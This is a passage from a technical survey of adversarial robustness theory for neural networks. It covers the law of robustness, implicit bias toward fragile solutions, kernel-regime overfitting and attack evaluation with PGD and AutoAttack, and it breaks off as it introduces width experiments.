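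*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) shows that networks produced by lazy training are vulnerable to small adversarial changes. In lazy training, each unit's weights stay within a constant times 1/√m of their starting values, where m is the network's width. Theorists often study this regime because they can prove that such networks learn and generalise. The networks remain almost linear near a given input, so a single gradient step of about 1/√d of the input's length flips the answer, where d is the input's dimension. With high probability over the starting weights, changes of about this size can cause errors on at least 90 per cent of inputs for every network in the regime. Adversarial training therefore does not help unless it moves the weights further. In the paper's experiments, robust accuracy rose as the weights were allowed to move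 further.

The theorem requires a width between about d^2.4 and e^(d^0.24), up to unspecified constants. If those constants are 1, no width qualifies for an MNIST digit, since the lower limit is about 8.8 million and the upper limit is about 140. A width can satisfy both limits only when the input has more than roughly 3 million dimensions. For images of ordinary size, the paper's experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. In them, changes of about 1/√d also fooled trained two-layer networks.

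### The law of robustness

Once a network has to fit data, having too few parameters can make it fragile, which is the opposite of what Szegedy and colleagues suspected. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that a small model must be steep somewhere if it fits noisy data closely.

Suppose there are n training examples with d input dimensions each, and the model has p parameters. Let σ² be the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label once the input is known. If a function f fits the training data better than the noise level,

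(1/n) Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)² ≤ σ² − ε

then, with high probability and up to constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant satisfies

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) √(nd/p)

A function that output the true average label at each point would have a squared error of about σ². A function with a lower training error has also fitted some of the noise.

The proof assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. In plain words, any function that changes slowly must be almost constant over nearly all of the data. Formally, for every function f with Lipschitz constant L,

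P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²))

where c is a constant that depends on the data. Take d = 784 and c = 1. A function with L = 5 can differ from its average by 1 or more on at most three inputs in 10 million. With L = 10 the limit is about 4 per cent of inputs, and with L = 28 the formula no longer restricts the function. High-dimensional Gaussian data satisfy isoperimetry, as do points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions.

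The core of the proof is a counting argument. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 at random, and fix one function with Lipschitz constant L before looking at the data. By isoperimetry, this function cannot be near +1 on a large share of inputs and near −1 on another large share. At least one of these regions has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). If both labels are common, the chance that the function fits all n examples is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²).

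A model with p parameters can represent infinitely many functions, but at a fine resolution they amount to roughly e^p different ones. The chance that any of them fits is then at most

e^p × exp(−nd/L²)

This is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p). For MNIST, n = 60,000 and d = 784, so nd is about 47 million. With p = 100,000 and L = 10, the expression is about e^100,000 × e^−470,000, so such a fit is practically impossible. With L = 22, the second factor is about e^−97,000, and the argument no longer rules out a fit.

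If we ignore the constants and the factor ε/σ, the Lipschitz constant for MNIST must be at least about 28 when p = n, 22 when p = 100,000, and 1 when p = 47 million. With inputs of length about 1, a constant of 28 means the output can change from −1 to +1 over a distance of 0.07. Fitting the data smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as the roughly n needed just to fit them.

### Noise, effective dimension and spare parameters

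The law requires label noise. Without it, a small model might contain a smooth function that is right everywhere, in which case no lower limit on size could hold. Bubeck and Sellke believe versions without noise may exist, but expect a proof would have to account for how networks learn as well as what they can represent.

The amount of noise also matters. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate that about 3.3 per cent of examples in the most-cited datasets have wrong or inaccurate labels. If that share of ±1 labels is flipped at random, σ is about 0.36. For a perfect fit, ε/σ equals σ, so the MNIST bound at p = n falls from 28 to 10, and it reaches 1 at about 6 million parameters instead of 47 million. A developer can also avoid the law by stopping training before the network starts to fit noise. Compressing a large trained network into a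 small one does not avoid it, because the small network still has too few parameters.

The relevant dimension may be much lower than the number of pixels, since real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of slightly more than 10 effective dimensions for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They add that data confined to a small region can behave as if they had more dimensions. For MNIST they assume between 15 and 150, so a network would need roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, networks began to reach good robust accuracy at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. The rough agreement is encouraging, but the comparison mixes different measures of robustness, and assuming a tenfold range of dimensions makes agreement much easier to reach.

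Bubeck and Sellke's estimate for ImageNet is shakier. They assume an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixel values and conclude that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The robustly trained networks of the time had 100 million to 1 billion, so they raise the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not exist because networks were too small. But if each of the 14 million images had only 40 effective dimensions, a robust model would need about 560 million parameters, which is within the range of those networks. Bubeck and Sellke describe the whole discussion as highly speculative.

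Enough parameters make smoothness possible but do not produce it. One smooth fit places a small bump of the right height at each training point:

f(x) = Σ g(‖x − x_i‖) · y_i

Here g equals 1 at distance 0 and falls smoothly to 0 at distance 1. Storing the points and labels takes n(d + 1) numbers, or about 47 million for MNIST, which matches the law. The function is smooth and fits the training set perfectly, but it is useless as a classifier because a new input on a high-dimensional sphere almost always lies more than 1 away from every training point, so the function returns zero for nearly all new inputs.

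Whether training finds a better smooth fit depends on which solution gradient descent selects. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Bombari and colleagues (2023) that enough parameters suffice for such a fit in a regime close to lazy training, but not in a model whose hidden features stay random. The positive result is hard to reconcile with the one by Wang and colleagues, though the two are not directly comparable because one concerns regression and the other classification.

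A large Lipschitz constant also only means that the function is steep somewhere. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. The law therefore does not show that a small network is fragile at typical inputs, the kind of fragility an attacker would exploit.

### Data without isoperimetry

Wu and colleagues asked what remains of the law if the inputs can follow any distribution in a bounded space. They replaced isoperimetry with a general inequality that lacks the factor d in the exponent, and obtained a weaker bound:

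Lip(f) ≥ ε √(n/p), up to constants

The table compares the bounds for MNIST, again ignoring constants and the factors for noise. The middle column uses the lowest effective dimension that Bubeck and Sellke assume.

| Parameters | √(nd/p), d = 784 | √(nd/p), d = 15 | √(n/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 28 | 3.9 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 22 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| 47 million | 1 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

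Values of 1 or less are almost uninformative, because any function that separates nearby examples with different labels needs a Lipschitz constant of about that size anyway. The weaker bound is therefore of little use once a model has more parameters than examples. Wu and colleagues suggest that moderate overparameterisation, with p in proportion to n, may be enough for a robust fit. They support this by saying that models with about a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, far fewer than the roughly 150 million obtained by multiplying n by the number of pixel values per image. But a weaker lower bound only leaves open the possibility of small robust models, without showing that they exist for any particular dataset.

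Their second bound does not involve the number of parameters at all:

Lip(f) ≥ ε n^(1/d), up to constants

As data accumulate in a bounded space, examples get closer together. When noise gives nearby examples different labels, any function that fits them must be steep between them, however large the model. Wu and colleagues conclude from this that too much data can hurt robustness, and suggest using fewer examples or padding the inputs with extra dimensions.

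For images, the effect is negligible if d is the number of pixels. With 60,000 examples and d = 784, n^(1/d) is 1.014, and halving the dataset lowers it to 1.013. The effect would be larger if an effective dimension of 10 could replace d, since n^(1/d) would then be 3. Either way, discarding data is a remedy only for models that fit noise, and stopping training earlier is another option for those models.

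### Average margins of classifiers

The original law concerns functions with continuous outputs. A classifier jumps from one label to another, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Measuring the steepness of its scores instead does not solve the problem, because multiplying all the scores by 10 raises their Lipschitz constant tenfold without changing any decision.

von Berg and colleagues measured the average margin instead, which they call class stability, S(f). For a finite set of classifiers on data that satisfy isoperimetry, they proved that any classifier that fits the training data clearly better than the best true error rate in the set must satisfy

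S(f) ≤ √(p/(nd)), up to constants

where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers and plays the role of the parameter count. When p is close to n, the average margin can be at most about 1/√d. This is the same scale at which a single gradient step fools a random network, although the proofs are quite different. An average margin that does not shrink as d grows requires about nd parameters.

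This result comes closer to adversarial examples than the original law because it concerns typical inputs. It still requires some unavoidable error, either from noisy labels or because no classifier in the set can represent the right answer. For infinite families of networks, von Berg and colleagues used a related measure, the guaranteed margin g/K averaged over the data, where g is the lead of the winning score and K is the Lipschitz constant of the scores.

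They tested the predictions on fully connected networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units each, and on convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. They trained each network to at least 99 per cent training accuracy. To estimate the margins, they attacked each image with increasing budgets until the label changed. Average margins increased with width and then tended to level off, roughly in line with test accuracy. Common measures based on the size of the weights did not follow this pattern. Margins also increased with width in MNIST networks whose units output only 0 or 1, where the scores are discontinuous.

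Margins grew with network size, as the theory predicts, but the theory does not explain why they levelled off. The largest eight-layer network for CIFAR-10 has about 36 million parameters, less than a quarter of nd when d is the number of raw pixel values, so the theoretical ceiling was still rising. von Berg and colleagues suggest that margins stop growing as a network approaches the best classifier that its architecture allows. Test accuracy for the fully connected networks was only about 50 per cent, so many of the answers that larger margins made more stable were wrong. The attacks also give only upper limits on the margins.

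Von Berg and colleagues found an exception when they trained four-layer networks on artificial Gaussian data with 784 dimensions and increased the variance, which weakens isoperimetry. When the data were concentrated, margins grew with width and then levelled off, as before, but when the data were more spread out, margins rose and fell irregularly and shrank in the widest networks. Extra width can therefore reduce stability under some conditions, though they say that confirming this would take a wider range of widths and more complex data.

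They also suggest that their law may help explain why large language models generalise well. This assumes that the models have enough capacity to fit their training text almost perfectly, and the capacity measurements by Morris and colleagues count against that assumption. A model too small to memorise its training text may never fit it below the noise level, and the law does not constrain a model that doesn't.

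All these bounds use the number of parameters, regardless of how a network arranges them. Von Berg and colleagues point to *Robustness in deep learning: The good (width), the bad (depth), and the ugly (initialization)* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which analyzes width, depth and starting weights separately. The results on random and lazily trained networks also suggest that a single parameter count is too crude. In those results, width hardly changes the size of a successful attack, extreme depth can make the output nearly constant, and a network whose weights stay close to their starting values remains fragile.

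### From training data to new inputs

The law describes how a model fits its training data, but users care about robustness on new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke called the link between the two a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives a partial answer for squared loss.

Let ρ be the attacker's budget in the ℓ2 norm. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, the attacker can move its output by at most Lρ. The worst-case loss on the training data is therefore at most

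(√(training loss) + Lρ)²

No function can have an average loss below the noise level σ² on new data, with or without an attacker. A smooth function that has fitted noise must therefore look more robust in training than it is. Suppose that 3.3 per cent of the ±1 labels are flipped, which makes σ² about 0.13, and that a function with L = 1 fits the training data perfectly, including the wrong labels. If the attacker can move an input by 0.1, the robust training loss is at most 0.01, but the robust loss on new data is at least 0.13.

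More and colleagues then asked how steep a function must be when this gap is present. They recovered the n^(1/d) bound of Wu and colleagues when they considered all functions with a given Lipschitz constant. When they considered only functions with small robust loss, which are closer to what successful training would produce, the bound also depended on the attacker's budget and the size of that loss. Their work clarifies why a robust fit may not carry over to new inputs. It does not show whether larger networks have that problem more often, because the bounds do not include the number of parameters and they ran no experiments.

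### Errors close to most inputs

Some theorists have argued that high input dimension alone puts misclassified inputs close to most inputs, whatever the network's size. Montanari and Wu trace the argument to several papers from 2018. Like the law of robustness, the argument relies on isoperimetry, but it applies it to the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

If a classifier has an error rate of 1 per cent on Gaussian data with a variance of 1 in each of d dimensions, the fewest inputs lie within any given distance of an error when the errors fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. That boundary is 2.33 from the centre of the data. At least half of all inputs are therefore within 2.33 of an error, and at least 99 per cent are within 4.65, whatever the shape of the error set.

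These distances do not grow with d, but the typical length of an input grows as √d. For d = 784 the typical length is 28, so for half of all inputs the nearest error is no further away than about 8 per cent of that length. For d = 150,528, the number of values in a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the figure is 0.6 per cent. Better accuracy increases the distances only slowly. For half of the inputs to be at least 10 away from any error, the classifier could make at most about one error in 10²³ inputs.

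If real images were spread out like this, neither adding nor removing parameters would help much unless it reduced the error rate. But the argument uses nothing specific to neural networks, so it would apply equally to a person who mislabels 1 per cent of the images. People do not seem to be fooled by changes this small, which suggests that real images are spread out differently. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found more direct evidence by measuring how small a share of the image space real classes occupy.

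The argument also applies only if the classifier makes some errors. If two classes are well separated, a classifier can place its boundary in the gap between them and make none, as in Tanay and Griffin's task with half-black and half-white images. Even where errors lie close to most inputs, isoperimetry does not explain why an attacker can find them so easily, because a nearby error could still be very hard to locate in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Montanari and Wu make this point to motivate their work on random networks, where near-linearity explains why following the gradient leads directly to a point where the network's answer changes.

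## Theory of training: which solution gradient descent selects

### Many perfect fits

An overparameterised network can fit its training data in infinitely many ways. If it has a million parameters and must match 60,000 target numbers, its parameters can typically move in about 940,000 independent directions without changing any output on the training data, to a first approximation.

In a linear model, gradient descent from zero finds the minimum-norm fit. Suppose the model is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the only training example is x = (1, 2), with target 1. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit it exactly, including (1, 0) and (−9, 5). For squared loss, the gradient is always a multiple of the input, so gradient descent from zero can move only along the direction (1, 2). It stops at (0.2, 0.4), the exact fit with the smallest norm.

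Researchers dispute how much networks owe to this kind of implicit bias. According to the volume hypothesis, most parameter settings that fit the data also generalise well, so almost any method of finding one would work. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) examines this idea in matrix factorisation, a simplified model that multiplies several weight matrices together to reconstruct a matrix from limited measurements. The paper compares gradient descent with "guess and check", which draws random weights until they fit the data. It proves that guess and check can become no better than a random draw that ignores the data as the model gets wider, but can approach perfect generalisation as the model gets deeper. Gradient descent generalised well throughout the experiments. The training algorithm can therefore matter a great deal in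 wide models, though these results concern accuracy, not robustness.

### Margins in parameter space and in input space

Gradient descent on a classification loss keeps changing the parameters even after every answer is right. If q is the network's score multiplied by the label, +1 or −1, the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−q)) and the exponential loss is e^(−q), and neither ever reaches zero. Scaling up all the parameters of a two-layer ReLU network then lowers either loss further, since doubling them multiplies every output by four. Theorists call networks that scale this way homogeneous. Scaling does not change the sign of any output, so the network's answers depend only on the direction of θ, the vector of all its parameters.

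Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) worked out where that direction goes under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the loss is low enough to guarantee that every training example is on the correct side, the parameters grow without limit and their direction approaches a stationary point of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(θ; x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i

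Gradient flow tends towards networks with a large margin in parameter space, meaning that their scores are large relative to the size of their parameters. A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but need not be even a local minimum.

For a linear classifier with score w · x, this margin is also a margin in input space. If the smallest correct score is 1, the nearest example lies 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so the smallest weights give the most robust classifier. In a network with hidden neurons, the two margins can conflict.

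Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate the conflict with d training examples. Example i has the value √d in coordinate i and zero everywhere else, and half the examples belong to each class. They compare two networks with one hidden neuron per example, both of which give every example a score of exactly 1 on the correct side. In the gated network, neuron j has weights 2x_j/d and a bias of −1, so it responds only to inputs fairly close to example j. In the zero-bias network, neuron j has weights x_j/d and no bias. For d = 784, where each input has length 28, their formulas give these values:

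| | Gated network | Zero-bias network |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared parameters | 1,572 | 785 |
| Change needed to flip an answer | at least 14 | about 1.4 |

The margin problem favours the zero-bias network because its parameters are smaller. Shifting scale between its two layers would reduce its total to 56 without changing the function. But the zero-bias network is about ten times easier to fool. An attacker can add 0.14 to each of the 392 coordinates that belong to the other class. Each addition raises one opposing neuron's output by only 0.005, but together they lower the score from +1 to −1. In the gated network, the biases keep those neurons switched off, so the same change has no effect.

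### Fragile solutions where robust ones exist

The example shows that the margin problem can prefer a fragile network, but not that training finds one. Vardi and colleagues proved that it does for two-layer ReLU networks of any width, under gradient flow with either loss. They assume that every input has length √d and that each class makes up at least a fixed share c of the m training examples. They also require the inputs to be nearly at right angles to one another:

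m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1))

Here p is the largest inner product between two different inputs, ignoring its sign.

Such data always allow a robust network. With one gated neuron per example, flipping an answer takes a change proportional to √d, which is the best possible scale because the examples themselves are only about that far apart. Yet every stationary point of the margin problem is fragile. For a suitable positive number η, the vector

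z = η(y₁x₁ + … + y_m x_m)

flips every training example if the attacker subtracts it from the positive ones and adds it to the negative ones. Its length is at most a constant times √(d/(c²m)). If m grows in proportion to d and p stays bounded, the attack keeps a constant size while the inputs grow as √d. For random inputs and roughly √d examples, the attack has a length of about d^(1/4), ignoring logarithms.

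This direction works because the stationarity conditions require each neuron's weights to be a weighted sum of training inputs. In neurons that raise the score, positive examples have positive coefficients and negative examples have negative ones. The signs are reversed in neurons that lower the score. Moving a positive example along −z therefore pushes up every score-lowering neuron and no score-raising neuron. The small effects add up, much as aligned pixel changes do in a linear classifier. Because z depends only on the training data, the same change also fools other two-layer networks trained on those data, which is one possible reason for the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues observed.

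In experiments on random inputs, Vardi and colleagues varied the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units and found that the size of the successful attack hardly changed. They also trained networks of width 1,000 on as many as d^1.5 examples, far more than the theorem allows. At least 92 per cent of the examples then had scores within 10 per cent of the smallest, and a change well below √d in a single direction still flipped the classification of all of these.

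### Accuracy and fragility from the same bias

Vardi and colleagues' theorem concerns attacks on training examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to new inputs from clustered data. Each of k clusters is a Gaussian cloud around a centre of length √d, with a standard deviation σ of at most 1 in each coordinate, and all inputs in a cluster share a label. There can't be too many clusters, and their centres must be nearly at right angles to each other. The training set needs at least k(ln d)² examples, so that it very probably includes some from every cluster.

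If gradient flow brings the average loss on n examples below 1/n, it approaches a network that classifies nearly all new inputs correctly. This holds at any width, so even a vast surplus of parameters does not reduce ordinary accuracy here. But a single vector, proportional to the sum of the cluster centres multiplied by their labels, flips the network's classification of nearly all new inputs. Its length is at most a constant times √(d/(c²k)), where c is now the smaller class's share of the clusters. Leaving constants aside, a network trained on data with 100 clusters is vulnerable to changes of a tenth of the input's length. A network with one gated neuron per cluster is just as accurate and withstands changes of up to √d/8, a bound that does not shrink as clusters are added.

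The intuition comes from a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of all the centres, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. It classifies these data correctly, but it is sensitive to changes in all k directions at once, so its slope is about √(k/d) and a change of about √(d/k) flips its prediction. Frei and colleagues proved that the trained ReLU networks, although not linear, are sensitive in the same k directions. The gated network is sensitive in only one of these directions near any given input.

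They also point out that an ordinary nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example, can be more robust. When the clusters are tight, this rule is also accurate, and fooling it takes a change proportional to √d. The task therefore does not require a fragile classifier. The law of robustness suggests that smooth fits to noisy data need many parameters, but here training does not find the robust solution even with unlimited width.

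### Averaged features and two remedies

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, traced the weakness to what individual neurons learn. They used a similar problem with K cluster centres μ_k, all of length 1 and at right angles. They conjectured that ReLU neurons come to point towards the average of all the positive centres or all the negative ones, which produces the classifier

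F(x) = max(0, Σ₊ μ_k · x) − max(0, Σ₋ μ_k · x)

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are sums over the positive and negative centres. The robust alternative has a separate neuron for each centre and raises each output to a power p:

F_p(x) = Σ₊ max(0, μ_k · x)^p − Σ₋ max(0, μ_k · x)^p

Suppose there are 50 positive and 50 negative centres, and the input is exactly one of the positive centres. Both classifiers give it a score of 1. An attacker subtracts 0.01 times every positive centre and adds 0.01 times every negative one, a change of total length 0.1. In F, the positive part falls from 1 to 0.5 and the negative part rises from 0 to 0.5, so they cancel and a slightly larger change would flip the answer. With p = 3, the score of F_p falls only to about 0.97, because each of the 50 negative terms is only 0.01³. In general, a change of length about 1/√K is enough to make F fail, while F_p with p of at least 2 withstands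 changes up to a length of about 0.71, however many clusters there are.

Min and Vidal changed the activation function to steer training towards neurons that each point at a single centre. For an input of length 1, their polynomial ReLU multiplies the usual output by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. A neuron that points towards the average of 50 centres has a cosine of only 0.14 with each of them. At p = 3, the extra factor cuts its response to 2 per cent of the ordinary ReLU value, while a neuron that points at a single centre keeps its full response to that centre. If p is too large, almost every response and gradient vanishes and training stalls. In experiments on real data, shallow networks with the new function were much more robust than ReLU networks.

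*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved the conjecture about ReLU neurons for gradient descent in its own version of the problem. Each neuron's weights come to contain all the centres of one class in nearly equal proportions. The paper's remedy is to change the labels rather than the activation function. When a two-layer network is trained to identify the individual cluster, its neurons learn separate centres. Merging its answers into the original two classes then gives a classifier whose robustness scales as √d, the best possible, instead of √(d/k). For photographs, the equivalent might be to label breeds instead of just "dog" and "cat". Li and colleagues also found averaged features on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and better robustness with finer labels. However, someone has to know the relevant subgroups and label them.

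Min and Vidal's 2024 robustness theorems describe the two classifiers but do not show whether training with the new function finds F_p. According to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026), Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow does find robust solutions of this kind on clustered data.

### How far the margin theorems reach

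The conditions on the data are strict. For inputs of 784 dimensions, Vardi and colleagues' inequality allows up to 261 training examples if all are exactly at right angles to each other. For random inputs, which are only roughly at right angles, the limit falls to about five. Frei and colleagues allow far more examples but few clusters. With σ = 1, their condition requires about 1.4 million dimensions for two clusters with orthogonal centres. With the much smaller σ = 1/√d, 784 dimensions are enough for two clusters but not for three. Their conditions also make the data linearly separable, meaning a single flat boundary could classify nearly all of the data, although they conjecture that the result holds more widely.

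The theorems also describe a limit, but people stop training before they reach it. To get close to the limit, Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, which required them to keep increasing the step size. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by following gradient descent for a finite time, but they assume small starting weights, fixed output weights and exactly orthogonal centres.

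All these proofs of fragility concern networks with one hidden layer. They show that gradient descent can fail to find a robust solution even when one exists, and their predictions about universal and transferable attacks match what happens in larger networks. It is still unknown whether the same mechanism accounts for much of the fragility of deep image classifiers.

### Slow convergence with two neurons

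Even when the margin problem has a robust solution, gradient descent may take very long to get there. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved this for a network with two neurons and a single input number:

f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂)

The training data are x = −1 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1. The best boundary is x = 0, which gives both examples a margin of 1. Gradient flow and gradient descent both approach this boundary once the loss is low enough that both examples are classified correctly.

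Each neuron eventually responds to only one example. With exponential loss and step size η, every step then adds ½η e^(−(w₁+b₁)) to both w₁ and b₁. It also adds ½η e^(−(b₂−w₂)) to b₂ and subtracts the same amount from w₂. The exponents contain the network's correct scores on the two examples, so the steps shrink exponentially as the scores rise, and the scores grow only like ln t, where t is the number of steps. The boundary lies at

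x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting parameters, while the denominator grows like ln t. For almost every starting point, the distance from the best boundary therefore shrinks as 1/ln t. Going from a thousand steps to a million only halves that distance, because ln 1,000 is 6.9 and ln 1,000,000 is 13.8.

The update rules can be followed from a particular start, w₁ = 3, w₂ = −1 and both biases zero, with η = 0.1:

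| Step | Boundary x* | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.140 | 0.860 |
| 1,000 | 0.137 | 0.863 |
| 1 million | 0.074 | 0.926 |
| 1 billion | 0.049 | 0.951 |

Training starts with the best possible boundary, moves away from it because the two weights differ in size, and then returns very slowly. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved that this happens with constant probability under a standard initialization that sets the biases to zero and draws the weights at random. Of their 10,000 simulated runs, 2,368 reached a small loss, and in about 10 per cent of those the numerator settled at 1 or more. To get within 0.01 of the best margin, the denominator must then reach about 100, which would take on the order of 10⁴³ steps.

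Smorodinsky and colleagues call this rate prohibitively slow, which is true for reaching the exact optimum. But the margin in the table never falls below 86 per cent of its best value, and a network with that margin has no meaningful blind spot. The result would matter more if large networks fell much further short of their best margin. The researchers think larger networks are highly unlikely to converge faster, because the same slow pair of neurons could arise inside them, but they did not prove this. Faster variants of gradient descent exist for linear models, though it is unclear whether they would reach equally robust solutions in networks.

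### Overfitting in the kernel regime

Longer training moves the two-neuron network closer to a robust solution, but moves the networks trained on clustered data closer to a fragile one. Long training is also risky when labels are noisy, because the network eventually fits the noise.

Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, analysed this danger in the neural-tangent-kernel regime, the infinite-width limit of lazy training. There, the effect of a small parameter change on the output stays the same throughout training. Training then amounts to regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called a kernel:

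K(x, x′) = ∇_θ f(x) · ∇_θ f(x′)

Two inputs are similar by this measure if the same parameter changes affect both outputs in the same way.

The network has to predict a number, equal to a true function of the input plus random noise. Hou and colleagues define adversarial risk as the average, over new inputs, of the largest squared error that an attacker can cause by moving the input up to a distance r. If the true function has smoothness s, the best rate that any method can guarantee with n examples in d dimensions is, up to constants,

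r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s+d))

The part of the error that depends on r remains even with unlimited data, because the true function varies across the inputs an attacker can reach. The rest is the usual error from limited data. Very wide networks provably achieve this rate if training stops at the right time, n^((d+1)/(2s+d)).

If training continues until the network fits every noisy label, the adversarial risk is instead at least a constant times ln(n r^d). Here n r^d is roughly the number of training examples within the attacker's reach. Since the network reproduces the noise at each of them, the attacker can move the input to the one with the most extreme noise. The largest of 100 normally distributed noise values is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the largest of 10,000 is about 3.9, so the risk grows with the number of examples within reach. The lower bound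 already applies before the fit is perfect, at any training time beyond n^(6/d + 1).

Narrow spikes like those in the Chebyshev example can make a model vulnerable to adversarial inputs even when overfitting is harmless on average. Hou and colleagues examined a modified kernel, adapted from Haas and colleagues (2023), that fits each noisy label with such a spike. Its average error falls to zero as data accumulate, but its adversarial risk grows without limit.

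In experiments on artificial data with one and five dimensions, and on a medical dataset with ten variables, adversarial risk and ordinary error both fell and then rose as training continued, so stopping early reduced both. A finite network with 100,000 hidden units, trained on ten noisy points, also developed sharp peaks at those points. Averaging the predictions over randomly perturbed inputs kept adversarial risk stable on the one-dimensional data but worked poorly on the other datasets.

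Overfitting therefore worsens adversarial risk in this regime. The increase comes from longer training on noisy labels rather than from more parameters, since the early-stopped and overfitted networks are equally wide and differ only in training time. Hou and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Fu and Wang that even adversarial training reduces robustness in very wide networks if it goes on too long.

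These theorems apply to real image classifiers only by analogy. They concern regression in a fixed number of dimensions, and the lower bound grows only if n r^d does. In five dimensions with r = 0.05, n r^d reaches 1 only with 3.2 million examples, and in hundreds of dimensions no realistic dataset would be large enough. The guarantee for early stopping also requires s to exceed d/2, so for 784-pixel images the true function would need more than 392 orders of derivatives. The kernel also stays fixed during training, so the theory doesn't cover how networks learn new features, which is the source of the problem in the clustered-data theorems.

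## Experiments that vary network size and measure adversarial error

The theorems about training do not establish how size affects real image classifiers. Researchers have tested this by training one kind of network at several sizes and attacking each in the same way. How they measure robust accuracy is important because a weak attack can make the comparison misleading.

### Projected gradient descent

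The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works like the gradient attack described earlier, except that it usually follows only the sign of the gradient:

x ← clip(x + α sign(∇_x L(θ; x, y)))

For an ℓ∞ budget ε, the clip operation keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the valid brightness range. For an ℓ2 budget ε, the attack instead scales the whole change down to length ε whenever it exceeds that length.

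In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained with an attack budget of 8 and a step of 2, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. For a pixel with brightness 100, the attack starts from a random point within the budget, say 105. If a brighter pixel raises the loss, the attack moves the value to 107 and then to 109, which it cuts back to 108 to stay within the budget. It recomputes the gradient at every step, so it may later darken the same pixel once the others have changed. The attack succeeds if the network's label changes. A single run can get stuck, so researchers often restart it from several random points.

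### Failed attacks and AutoAttack

A test counts an image as robust when the attack fails, whatever the reason for the failure. Suppose a two-class network scores the correct label 5 points above the other. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that lead is 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.007, which is large enough for PGD to use. If all the network's scores are multiplied by 100, every decision stays the same, but the lead becomes 500 and the slope falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷. A 32-bit number cannot represent a value that small, so the computer rounds it to zero and PGD has no direction to move in. The attack then fails and the image is counted as robust, even though the network is exactly as fragile as before.

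If larger networks have larger score leads, PGD may fail in this way more often on them and make them look more robust than they are.

AutoAttack reduces the risk by combining four attacks and counting an image as robust only if all four fail. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Chen, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) describe two of them as versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and replace the cross-entropy loss. One uses the Carlini-Wagner loss, which is based on the gap between the correct label's score and the highest wrong score, so its gradient does not shrink as the gap grows. The other divides a similar gap by another difference between scores, so multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change the loss, and it targets one wrong label after another. The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary, looks for the smallest change that crosses the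 decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradient, so a vanishing gradient does not affect it. It tries random changes and keeps the ones that help.

The extra attacks in AutoAttack usually lower measured accuracy only slightly on networks trained to resist attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues put robust accuracy about one percentage point higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. The gap can be far larger when the gradient is uninformative.

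### Ten widths of three networks

Chen and colleagues suspected that failed attacks had caused a long disagreement about network size. Some earlier experiments had found large networks more robust, but they relied on PGD attacks without checking whether the attacks had worked.

The experiments used a fully connected network and a convolutional network on MNIST digits, and a residual network on CIFAR-10 photographs. (A residual network adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which makes deep networks easier to train.) Each network had ten versions of different widths, ranging from underparameterised to overparameterised, with the other settings fixed. The training sets were small, with 3,000 digits and 20,000 photographs, and each test used 1,000 images. All the networks were trained normally, without adversarial images.

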